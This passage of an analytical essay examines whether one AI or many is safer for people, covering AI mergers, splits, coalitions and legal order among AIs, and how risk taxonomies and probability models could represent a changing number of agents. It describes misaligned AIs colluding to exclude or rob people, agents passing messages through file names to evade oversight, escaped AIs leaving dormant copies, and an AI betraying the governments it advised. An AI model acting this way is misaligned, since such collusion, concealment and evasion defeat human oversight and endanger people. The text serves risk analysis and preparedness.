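Rainey observes that companies vary and compete, as organisms do, but don't ordinarily reproduce. AI might change this. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, it could copy that system into new settings, recruit people there and so produce descendants that resembled it. Competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and Rainey expects that they would keep people only to the extent that those people followed the AI's routines. Groups of AIs that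 spread in this way would resemble evolving lineages more than today's companies do.

### Copying, inspection and design

Cells make mistakes when they copy their genes, and some of those mistakes lead to cancer. AI copies can catch such mistakes by comparing checksums. This is the main reason to expect AI copies to stay united more easily than the cells of a body.

AIs can also pass on what they learn, which animals can't do through their genes. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes AI systems that could inherit traits their predecessors had acquired, and improve by design instead of by random mutation. A skill or a changed goal that one copy acquired in the morning could be in every copy by the evening. A tumour grows mainly by cell division, but *Ecology of AI Agents* notes that a population of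 AI agents can also grow by recruiting existing systems. A disloyal group that could persuade or reprogram loyal copies might therefore spread much faster than one that had to find computers for new copies.

Bodies and employers both rely on indirect signs. TP53 responds to evidence of damage inside a cell, such as abnormal proteins, and an employer looks at a manager's results. AIs might be able to read each other's goals directly, and Dai's argument for merging depends on something close to this. Current methods can't read an AI's goals reliably. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people will inevitably judge increasingly complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures. Two AIs could be better than people at inspecting an AI's goals. If they aren't, they would choose a successor much as owners choose a chief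 executive, and would face agency costs too.

The slowness of evolutionary transitions doesn't show that AI mergers would be slow, because AIs could design their mergers deliberately. The microbes that formed the first complex cell had no plan, and their partnership lasted because cells that contained it left more descendants. Two AIs could agree on weights, test their successor and build its defences before either gave up any power.

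Researchers disagree about how far design will replace selection. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs spread in open environments without anyone in charge. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that current AI development resembles the domestication of animals, because developers set the tests and control which systems they copy.

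Müller and his co-authors answer that breeding can fail too. Farmers bred animals for traits that had little to do with escaping, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, which makes escape easier. Imperfect control also favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The same selection could act on an AI's own copies if they varied and could start new copies without permission. An AI that copied itself only from a stored original would largely avoid this problem.

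One advantage of selection over design is that it requires no foresight. Animals evolved defences against cancer because, over hundreds of millions of years, those with poor defences left fewer descendants. Elephants' ancestors, for example, gained extra copies of TP53-like genes as they evolved larger bodies. An AI that went from thousands of copies to billions within a few years would have to work out in advance which defences it needed. If it were a singleton and chose the wrong ones, there would be no rival lineage with better defences to replace it.

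## Whether rivalry between AIs protects people

If a singleton has the wrong goals, no rival is left to oppose it, so people may be safer with many AIs than with one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support this view with a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can speak for people. They tentatively judge that people are safer in the second case.

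That holds only if the AIs' chances of being aligned are largely independent, the AIs stay separate, the aligned ones keep enough influence to protect people, and the AIs don't fight wars that kill the people caught between them.

### A tenth of many AIs

If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, a group of three has a 27% chance of including at least one aligned AI. The chance rises to 65% with ten AIs, and it takes 44 to reach 99%. A world with three or four leading AIs, like those in the AI Futures Project's stories, would therefore probably have no aligned AI among them.

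The chances that different AIs are aligned may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and data. If one shared flaw determined whether every AI was aligned, there would be a 10% chance that all were aligned and a 90% chance that none was, so a thousand AIs would be no safer than one. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns of a similar problem with today's AI agents. A single unusual situation can make all agents of one kind fail at once, and an observer may mistake their shared error for agreement.

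For someone who values the future in proportion to the share that people control, a guaranteed tenth of it is worth no more than a 10% chance of all of it, even if the chances are independent. The argument for many AIs works for someone who cares much more about whether humanity survives than about how much of the universe it gets. On that view, many AIs are safer than one as long as people have a better than 10% chance of surviving among them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that one AI could be safer if the risk of lasting war between many AIs is high.

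The aligned tenth of the AIs may also be too few to protect anyone. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge argues that a population of AIs could contain a rogue member, much as societies contain criminals, if enough of the others were aligned and attacking wasn't much easier than defending. In the thought experiment, however, the aligned AIs are a small minority, so the others could contain them.

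That minority might also shrink. Millidge notes that AIs that devote some of their effort to helping people may grow more slowly than AIs that devote all of it to growth. Suppose aligned AIs start with 10% of the world's computing power and double it every 13 months, while the others double theirs every 12. The aligned share would be about 6% after ten years and less than 1% after fifty.

On the other hand, Millidge thinks that if no early AI takes over, developers can study the first AI's failures before building the next, so the 10% figure could rise. With a singleton, developers have no such chance to learn and must succeed the first time.

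Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that having more AI projects makes it harder for humanity to decide against building such AIs, and harder to detect and disable dangerous ones. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* points out that obedient AIs can be dangerous too, because spreading powerful AI among more people makes it more likely that one of them will use it destructively. If each of 20 owners independently had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 33%. The post argues that preventing this would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold ultimate power.

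### When one AI defeats the rest

If one AI conquers the others, the outcome for people again depends on whether a single AI is aligned. If the winner is the AI that started first, the chance that it is aligned is still about 10%. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", in which the extra constraints on aligned AIs make them slightly less capable. If an aligned AI were half as likely to win as a misaligned one, the chance of an aligned winner would fall to about 5%.

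In his commentary on the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Veld lists advantages for both misaligned and aligned AIs. A misaligned AI can use harmful methods that an aligned one would refuse, and it can act without asking people for permission. An aligned AI can count on human support if people work out which AI to trust. It also benefits from telling the truth about itself, since a false story is easier to pick apart. In Veld's plot, human support matters most, because the American government gives the aligned Elara-3 most of OpenBrain's computing power.

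Rivalry might also hasten an attack on people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that if two misaligned AIs exist, one might confront humans to get ahead of the other. An AI that would otherwise have waited until it had a 90% chance of success might strike at 60%. People would have less time to prepare but a better chance of defeating the attack.

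### Alliances that leave people out

Some people propose playing misaligned AIs off against each other, for example by having each AI supervise another and rewarding it for reporting misconduct. In *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, Ruthenis replies that AIs could still unite against people even if they hated each other more than they hated people, because they could negotiate with each other much more easily than with people.

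Ruthenis imagines a tribe whose land attracts two rival industrial nations. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the nations' envoys meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and they understand each other much better. To gain an advantage in another dispute, one nation hints to its rival about the tribe's offer. The rival grows suspicious, and the trap loses its value. The rival then makes a better counter-offer, and the two nations reach a settlement that harms the tribe.

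AIs could also design a successor and check its goals, but people who can't specify their own values precisely couldn't check whether it served them. An AI could help them check, though Ruthenis sees no reason why a misaligned one would, since each extra party to the deal reduces the others' shares.

One reader doubted that AIs would get the chance to negotiate. Developers could give each AI a separate task and clear its memory afterwards, as many online services do after each request. That would make a conspiracy harder, though agents in the OpenAI incident that Anderson reviewed exchanged messages through file names.

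Another reader argued that misaligned AIs would also be at odds with one another. Partly aligned AIs would unite around humanity's interests, which they shared, and the rest might form a rival bloc.

Misaligned AIs also have a reason to be cautious about robbing aligned ones, because they could gain more by robbing each other. Suppose 100 AIs have one unit of resources each, and ten of them are aligned. If the other 90 seize those ten units, each ends up with about 1.11. If any 51 AIs seize everything from the other 49, each ends up with about 1.96. A misaligned AI that helps rob the aligned ones should therefore worry that a smaller group will rob it next. Millidge thinks an obvious solution is for AIs to share the universe in proportion to their power, which would give the aligned AIs a tenth of it if the others let them take part.

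With fewer AIs, people might have more influence than their strength suggests. Suppose misaligned AIs A and B have 45 units of power each, and people and their one aligned AI have 10 between them. Any two of the three sides can defeat the third. A could promise people 20% of the world for their help against B and keep 80%, whereas it would get only 50% if it split the world evenly with B. This supports Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's point that small states can gain influence by joining coalitions.

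But once B is defeated, A no longer needs people's help and can take back what it promised. People could rely on the deal only if it had an enforcer they could check. Without one, their influence lasts only as long as the rivalry does.

### The comparison with European empires

Kokotajlo has compared AIs to the European powers, which fought one another constantly but divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves fairly peacefully. He imagines a Native American prophet who tells his tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power in Europe, advice that would have been disastrous. He expects several AIs could likewise compete fiercely and still agree to exclude people.

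Africa fits the comparison best. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. North America fits less well, because Britain and France fought long wars there and many native nations allied with one against the other. The reader who expected partly aligned AIs to side with people described colonisation as a race with very little cooperation. This reader thought choosing the right ally helped some peoples, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock.

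Ruthenis asked in reply how often playing the colonisers against each other had left the colonised better off. The Cherokee did survive as a nation, but the United States forced most of them off their land in the 1830s. Native nations that had played the French against the British could no longer do so after France gave up its mainland North American territory in 1763. Siam kept its independence between British and French colonies, though it ceded land to both empires. In these cases, rivalry gave weaker peoples time and sometimes better terms, but rarely lasting safety.

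The comparison with European powers may be too hopeful in one respect, because those powers often wanted local people as workers, trading partners or soldiers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a misaligned AI that is too powerful for people to punish but must compete with other AIs for what people produce. If one AI took 80% of people's output and its rival took 60%, people who could move would have a reason to switch. This competition stops protecting people once AIs can make everything more cheaply themselves.

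In another respect, the comparison may be too bleak. No empire took part in the division of Africa mainly to defend Africans, but if some AIs are aligned, they could represent people and negotiate as fast and as well as the other AIs.

### Law among AIs

Hanson thinks people should worry less about AIs' values and more about whether AIs obey the law. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he compares the arrival of much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need a country that respects their property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, humans could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson adds that robots would then have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees.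 His argument depends on robots gaining power gradually and respecting the law at every step.

AI agents may well start out relying on human law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expects them to use contracts and sometimes courts, for example to license a patent or close an investment. But people would still be running the courts then, so this is weak evidence about whether the agents would keep human law once they could replace it.

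In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Katja Grace explains how law could protect a weak group among powerful agents that don't care about its welfare. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. An agent that wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without anyone reporting the plan. The robbery would also set a precedent, which should make the robbers fear being robbed next.

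Suppose ten AIs have nine units of property each and people have ten. If the AIs seize people's property and share it equally, each AI will have ten units. The seizure is a bad deal for an AI if it adds more than ten percentage points to the chance that the AI later loses everything. If people had only one unit, an added risk of 1.1 percentage points would be enough to deter each AI.

Grace acknowledges that compassion and conformity also help to keep human societies stable, and AIs might have neither. A few very powerful agents could also organise a takeover more easily than millions of weaker ones. She worries most about an obvious line between AIs and humans. If every AI expects the others to side against people, none has to risk recruiting them, and AIs could rob people without fearing that they will be next. She therefore prefers a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations,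 all under the same laws. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly recommends that humans and robots live intermingled so that many alliances include both.

Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge won't need law among themselves, which also undermines Grace's account. A joint successor would have no rivals to fear if it took people's property. A treaty enforced by a machine like Consensus-1 could have much the same effect, because it would keep the peace among the AIs that signed it without protecting anyone else. Dai also notes that even if many people survived in comfortable retirement, humanity would probably lose most of what it could have achieved with the universe's resources.

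This reply is stronger the sooner AIs can make such arrangements. If joint successors and trustworthy enforcers take years to develop, AIs may need shared law in the meantime, and people could use that time to build their own safeguards. Dai's argument gives no reason to expect the law to last once AIs can make these arrangements.

### Mergers and splits

A merger could protect people better than a coalition if the successor gave their interests some weight, because it would have no reason to renegotiate. But a small weight may protect them very little. Suppose a successor gives an aligned AI's goals a weight of 0.1 and a factory-building AI's goals a weight of 0.9. With the square-root utilities from the earlier examples, it would devote about one unit of resources in 100 to people's interests, and if utility is proportional to resources, it would devote none.

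Even 1% of a galaxy could be ample for people, provided that the merged AI left them somewhere to live. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, two misaligned AIs merge, and the resulting AI kills almost everyone.

A split inside a misaligned AI could help people if it happened before a takeover. A group of copies that broke away might reveal the others' plans in return for protection. After a takeover, two new rivals might still want human help, but people would probably have little to offer. Neither rival would likely be aligned, since misaligned goals could change in countless ways and few of those changes would align them with human interests.

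If an aligned AI splits, people may lose part of their protection. Suppose an aligned singleton runs a million copies and half of them acquire other goals. People still have a defender, but it now faces an equally strong opponent. Both may control weapons, and a war between them could kill people even if neither side targets them.

### Harm without an alliance or a change in number

People could also lose control without any merger, conquest or conspiracy. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells several stories in which humanity goes extinct but no single AI or person causes it. In one, companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people. They also sell people cheap goods, so governments struggle to show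 that anyone is being harmed. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are dangerous, they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch attributes this outcome to competitive pressure, which would produce much the same result even if different companies took the same steps in a different order. He therefore proposes reducing that pressure as well as giving each AI better goals.

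Some aligned companies would help in Critch's story, but they might not be enough. If a tenth of the companies were aligned, they could buy farmland and reservoirs and keep them for people. But they couldn't set aside a tenth of the atmosphere, because the other companies' factories would change the air everywhere. Protecting the air would require a rule that bound every company.

In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One grows faster than the others, but to avoid a conflict they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own in case of a later war. The agreement is not meant to destroy people, and it prevents a war. The number of powers stays at three, but humanity still dies as the resources it needs run out.

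Critch also describes wars that begin by accident. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and promise massive retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The standoff causes these deaths without any AI trying to take over.

### An aligned AI in the negotiations

People might gain from having an aligned AI in the negotiations. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the aligned AI, Elara-3, keeps the White House informed, and the deal spares Earth and gives the United States and its allies a quarter of space.

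Agent-4 and Deep-2 get the other three-quarters, despite having only a 10% chance of taking over. They can ask for so much because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. People survive because Elara-3 cares about them, but that concern also weakens its bargaining position.

Other governments have no such representative. Leaders in the countries that host Agent-4 and Deep-2 trust Consensus-1 because they don't know about the division of space and think the treaty is much narrower than it is. Elara-3 later helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which learn too late that the AIs advising them had betrayed them.

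The outcome depends on one of the three AIs being aligned. Veld says he had Elaris succeed at alignment partly because he is more optimistic about it than the rest of the AI Futures Project's team. If each AI independently had the 10% chance of being aligned used in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three was. The AIs could then have divided Earth along with the rest of space in the same negotiations.

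## How risk classifications and models can represent a changing number of agents

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, three AIs with different goals settle the future of Earth and space in December 2027. By the end of 2028, a fourth AI, Consensus-1, enforces their settlement. A classification that allows only one number can describe the scenario at only one of those dates. Most published classifications use the later date or don't count AIs at all.

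### What existing classifications count

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define polarity by the outcome and seek a single probability that the outcome is unipolar. Their timing model has one round of attack and defence, so a world in which both AIs survive that round counts as multipolar even if they merge a year later.

Suppose the leading AI has a 30% chance of conquering its rival at once. If it fails, the two AIs merge at a constant rate of 0.3 a year, so the expected remaining wait is 3.3 years at any point until they merge. The chance that the world has one agent is then 30% at the start, 48% after a year and 84% after five years. Two forecasters who agree on these numbers could still describe the world differently, one as probably multipolar and the other as probably unipolar, because they have different dates in mind.

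*Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue's paper for a January 2026 workshop, borrows Aristotle's division of governments into rule by one, by a few and by many. It treats a singleton as rule by one, a multipolar world as rule by a few, and an "ecosystem" of interdependent AIs, people and companies as rule by many. Inoue may be right that nearly all conceivable situations converge into these three forms, but the scheme has no place for an oligarchy whose members jointly build a single ruler. Aristotle discussed how one kind of government turns into another in a later book of the *Politics*.

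Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* does allow for change, but only from a multipolar world to a singleton. It treats singletons as always stable because an established singleton has both the motive and the means to suppress rivals. It also assumes that agents with the same utility function coordinate well enough to count as one. Its routes to a singleton include a negotiated surrender. If the weaker of two AIs holds 30% of their combined resources, the stronger could rewrite itself to spend up to 30% on the weaker one's goals. The framework would classify the result of this merger as a singleton, the same as the result of a conquest that gives the loser nothing.

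People who compare takeover stories often count the AIs at the moment of takeover. On that count, Kokotajlo's 2019 argument about gradual progress describes a unipolar takeover, because one AI finally defeats the rest, while Critch's story of three automated organisations that divide the planet is multipolar. The label "unipolar" doesn't reflect that Kokotajlo's story also has a period with several capable AIs, with many at work across the economy when the takeover begins.

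*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, first classifies risks by whether one group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the AI. If no group is, the risk is called diffusion of responsibility. The other five types depend on what the AI's makers expected and intended, and on whether they acted for a state. *TASRA* also distinguishes cases by how many people delegate to how many AIs. Two countries that each rely on their own AI are a case of "multi/multi delegation". A merger that replaces both AIs with a joint successor moves the scenario into the "multi/single" category.

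They add that a taxonomy is worth having if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Covering every possible case is not enough, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would do that without teaching anyone anything.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) takes a group of agents as given and sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, and agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents may also collude when people want them to compete. To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models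 without the fine-tuning. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, though an observer who saw only the blocked road might have taken the failure for a conflict.

In this scheme, a split would change a case from miscoordination to conflict. A merger could take the case out of the scheme, since Hammond and colleagues leave aside risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI. For example, if two rivals built a joint successor, the case would move from the literature on multi-agent risks to the literature on single AIs.

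Hammond and colleagues come closest to describing a changing number of agents when they discuss groups that acquire goals or abilities that no member has. A single termite can't build a mound and has no plan to, but it is useful to describe the colony as trying to build one. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing goals only where this helps to predict behaviour. This suggests counting a group as one agent when that predicts its behaviour better than treating its members separately. In early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents. The OpenAI swarm that Anderson reviewed in 2026 is now a possible example.

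Classifications of "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, mostly don't specify how many systems are involved. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers "one or more" systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) presents that scheme alongside one that separates passive cases, where people hand over important decisions, from active ones, where an AI works around its overseers. Under either scheme, a merger of two escaped AIs would change the classification only if it changed the harm or how the AIs acted towards people.

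In one of these schemes, the number of agents affects how an emergency team should respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial incidents, in which an advanced AI deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, which include groups of AIs that interact too fast for people to oversee. It recommends circuit-breakers, automatic stops like those that halt stock trading, for accidental incidents, and measures that escalate step by step for adversarial ones, because the opponent adapts and may leave dormant copies behind. Suppose a group of trading agents competes for resources and then becomes a single agent with aims of its own. Cutting the links between the agents would have solved the problem in the first week, but by the third week the agent could have hidden copies that reconnect when the links return. Gruetzemacher accepts that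 the two kinds of incident can overlap, but a response team would also need to notice when one was turning into the other.

### One scenario and its labels

The table applies the labels "unipolar" and "multipolar" to the 2026 scenario at successive dates.

| Period | Arrangement among the AIs | What holds it in place | Accurate label |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Four rivals in four companies | Human oversight | Neither, as people are still in charge |
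| October 2027 | Agent-4 and Deep-1 secretly work together | Each needs the other | Neither |
| December 2027 to spring 2028 | Three AIs keep a treaty | Surveillance, inspections and a shutdown of most AI chips | Multipolar |
| Spring to late 2028 | Consensus-1 starts work on the first new chips | Checks on datacentres, then Consensus-1 itself | Multipolar, becoming unipolar |
| From the end of 2028 | Consensus-1 enforces the deal on the other three | Consensus-1 | Unipolar |
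| Later decades | Agent-4 and Deep-2 pursue their own goals in space | Consensus-1, if it can act there | Unipolar if it can, multipolar if it can't |

"Unipolar" describes the ending correctly, but the three AIs agreed on their shares of the universe a year before the term applied. A government that prepared only for a unipolar world might focus on inspecting Consensus-1, when the AIs had already made the bargain that shaped it. "Multipolar" is accurate for about a year, but it suggests that three rivals are keeping one another in check, even though two of them have been partners since October.

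Counting the agents at each date would still leave some doubt. The United States lets other governments fine-tune Elara-3 for their own needs, and criminal groups run copies of Agent-4. If any of those copies acquired lasting goals of its own, the number of agents would change even though the right-hand column might not.

### When one label is enough

Classifying scenarios as either unipolar or multipolar lets a reader compare dozens of them quickly. It also suits forecasting questions, which need answers that someone can eventually check. If two AIs merge within a week of becoming powerful, calling the world unipolar is wrong only for that week. Someone who cares mainly about what fills the galaxies over billions of years can reasonably ignore a phase that lasts two years.

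A label can also guide preparation. Hoffman suggests that if a singleton is likely, the values of that one AI may be the only problem that matters. If several powers are likely to last, it may matter more to build institutions that give all of them, including people, a lasting reason to cooperate.

Engineers face a similar choice when they study groups of machines that exchange messages to agree on a shared value, such as an average of their readings. They usually assume that no machine joins or leaves. According to *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), that is reasonable if arrivals and departures happen on a different timescale from the process under study. In larger groups the process takes longer and changes become more likely, so the assumption becomes less reasonable. Suppose each AI splits at a rate of 0.05 a year and a treaty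 takes a year to negotiate. The chance that no AI splits during the talks is 90% with two AIs and 37% with twenty.

The defence of a single label is therefore strongest when there are few AIs, when their number changes quickly and then stops changing, and when nothing people could do in the meantime would affect the result. The last condition is hard to meet. If the world will be multipolar for two years and unipolar afterwards, people need both of the preparations that Hoffman describes, and they need the institutions first, because the AIs will settle the successor's values during those two years. The argument from the final state also assumes that the changes end, but a singleton that can split may not be final.

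### Phases and dated transitions

The simplest improvement is to label each phase, as in "multipolar until late 2028, then unipolar". This shows when rivalry ends but not how. The race ending of *AI 2027*, in which two misaligned AIs build a joint successor, would have the same phases as a story in which the American AI destroyed the Chinese one in 2029.

A list of dated transitions distinguishes those stories. For each change, it would give the date, the kind of change, the systems involved, whose goals survive, and what prevents a reversal. The entry for the race ending might read: "2029 to 2030, merger of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 into Consensus-1; both sets of goals survive, according to a note; the old chips are gone." The slowdown ending is also unipolar, but its entry would record a treaty whose parties keep their own goals and whose enforcer prevents a reversal.

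Filling in the list also requires a writer to make decisions that a label lets them skip. For the October 2027 deal between Agent-4 and Deep-1, the entry under "what prevents a reversal" is that each AI needs the other. A reader can then ask how long they will need each other, which is more useful than arguing about whether "merger" is the right word.

But a list describes only one history, so a forecaster who thinks a merger might happen in 2028, in 2035 or never would need three lists.

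### Three systems and five groupings

A state model handles many histories at once. It consists of the possible states of the world and the rates at which the world moves between them. If each state records which systems form one agent, three systems a, b and c have five possible states:

- {a} {b} {c}, three agents
- {a, b} {c}, two agents
- {a, c} {b}, two agents
- {b, c} {a}, two agents
- {a, b, c}, one agent

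A merger moves the world down this list and a split moves it back up. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each pair of agents merges at a rate of 0.5 a year and that nothing ever splits. With three agents there are three pairs, so some merger happens at a rate of 1.5 a year and the first takes 1/1.5 = 0.67 years on average. Only one pair is then left, and it takes another 1/0.5 = 2 years. Full unification takes 2.67 years on average. The chances of each number of agents are:

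| Years elapsed | Three agents | Two agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 58% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 48% | 47% |
| 3 | 1% | 32% | 67% |
| 5 | Under 1% | 12% | 88% |

The world spends three-quarters of the average unification period with exactly two agents. Starting with more AIs changes this less than one might expect. With n agents and a rate r for each pair, the average time to full unification is

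(2/r) × (1 − 1/n)

which is 3.6 years for ten AIs and never more than four years, however many there are at the start. Early mergers are quick because there are so many pairs, and the last one always accounts for more than half of the total. If the rates were really the same for every pair, the stage with two rivals would deserve most of the planning.

Merger rates probably wouldn't be the same for every pair of agents. Suppose agent a is aligned with people and agents b and c are not, and b and c merge at a rate of 1 a year while a merges with each of them at only 0.25. The total rate is 1.5 a year, the same as if every pair merged at 0.5, so the first merger still takes 0.67 years on average and leaves two agents. But the chance that it joins b and c against a is two-thirds instead of one-third. A model that tracked only the number of agents would give the same forecast for the first merger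 in both cases, although people would be in much more danger when b and c are more likely to merge.

The five states also leave out unbreakable treaties, which reduce the number of top-level powers but not the number of agents. If each state also records which agents such a treaty binds together, the number of states rises from five to twelve. Five states have three separate agents, one for each way treaties could group them. Six have two agents, with or without a treaty, and one has a single agent. Representing the 2026 scenario would require these extra states, since its three AIs never merge.

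The number of possible groupings soon becomes unmanageable. Four systems can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975, not counting treaties. A practical model would treat all copies of one AI as a single system until there was reason to think they had diverged, and leave out AIs too weak to affect the result.

### Adding splits

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two systems, that two separate agents merge at a rate of 0.3 a year, and that a merged agent splits at a rate of 0.1 a year. In the long run, splits and mergers must happen equally often, so

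(share of time as one agent) × 0.1 = (share of time as two agents) × 0.3

which means that the world is unified 75% of the time. A typical period of unity lasts ten years and a typical period of division lasts just over three. "Unipolar" is wrong for a quarter of the time and "multipolar" for three-quarters, and neither describes an ending, because there isn't one.

The share of time the world is unified may not be what matters most to people. This world goes through about 7.5 splits a century. If each split had a 10% chance of starting a war that killed everyone, the chance of such a war within a hundred years would be a little over 50%, even though one AI would be in charge most of the time. If splits and mergers both happened ten times less often, the world would still be unified 75% of the time, but the chance of such a war over the century would be much lower.

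New arrivals, like splits, can end a period with a single agent. Suppose merged agents never split, each pair merges at a rate of 0.5 a year, and developers release a new AI with its own goals every two years on average. The world would then have a single agent only about 42% of the time. Hoffman avoids this result by assuming that a singleton stops anyone from building a competitor, so the world stays unified once it has a single agent.

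### Models with changing membership

Researchers who study groups of interacting machines call a group open if members can join or leave while it is running. Models of open groups are still fairly uncommon. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of methods agents use to predict one another, found that virtually all the work it covered assumed a constant number of agents. *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus* (2019) points out that even basic ideas such as "state" and "stability" are hard to apply to open groups. Engineers often call a system stable if it returns to its old state after a disturbance, but a group that has lost two members and gained one can't return to its old list of members' positions.

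In *PLATO*, Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026) offer a more recent model, which they tested on simulated firefighters. At each step, a rule builds a new game from the current agents and fires. A new fire gives every firefighter an extra option. When a firefighter runs out of suppressant, it leaves the game, and the rest continue with the same rewards as before.

That rule covers part of what a model of AI mergers would need. In a merger, two agents leave and one arrives, but the new agent's goals come from the two that left, perhaps with weights they bargained over. In a split, one agent leaves and two arrive, at least one of them with goals that nobody chose. Saleh Abadi and colleagues call changes in an agent's own goals or abilities "frame openness" and leave them for future work. A merger or split combines that kind of change with a change in membership.

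### Inputs that nobody can estimate

The worked examples need rates for mergers and splits, and nobody can yet estimate either. There are no past mergers between rival AIs to count. Today's experiments measure whether models keep promises in games or stick to written instructions, and turning those results into a yearly rate for far more capable AIs would be guesswork. Published scenarios give dates, but they are a handful of invented histories, some by overlapping groups of writers, so they can't be used to calculate a frequency.

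A result like 75% depends heavily on the guessed merger and split rates. If the merger rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 3 a year and the split rate anywhere from 0.01 to 1, the share of time spent as one agent could be anything from 3% to more than 99%.

The assumption that rates stay constant may be just as important. It implies that an agent that has held together for fifty years is as likely to split next year as one that formed yesterday. A successor might instead find and repair its weaknesses over time. If the split rate started at 0.1 a year and halved every five years, about 49% of merged agents would never split, and labeling those worlds by their final state would make sense again. But gradual changes in goals could also build up unnoticed, which would make the rate rise with age.

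The rates also depend on what people do. Closer monitoring might slow a secret merger, and a threat to shut both AIs down might speed it up. A model can still show which guesses about the rates matter. In the example with three AIs, halving the merger rate doubles the average time to unification from 2.67 to 5.33 years. If people are safer while the AIs remain separate, this is a reason to look for policies that slow mergers.

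Planners can prepare for the changes without knowing the rates. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose that governments choose crisis scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. They describe each of four classes of threat, including loss of control, with three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. They then look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations in a class. They want planners to declare the features in advance because hand-picked lists tend to be lopsided. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism.

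None of their features concerns the number of AIs. Adding one, such as whether that number changes during the crisis, would double the number of scenarios in each class from eight to sixteen. The extra work would be a real burden, since a shortage of staff time had already limited the team's pilot to 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list. But in the pilot, the required capabilities differed about as much between scenarios in the same class as between scenarios in different classes, so the choice of features seems to matter at least as much as the choice of threat. For example, a government that has planned to shut down one company's rogue AI may have the legal powers and engineers for that job but nobody who can inspect a treaty-enforcing AI that two rival AIs designed together.
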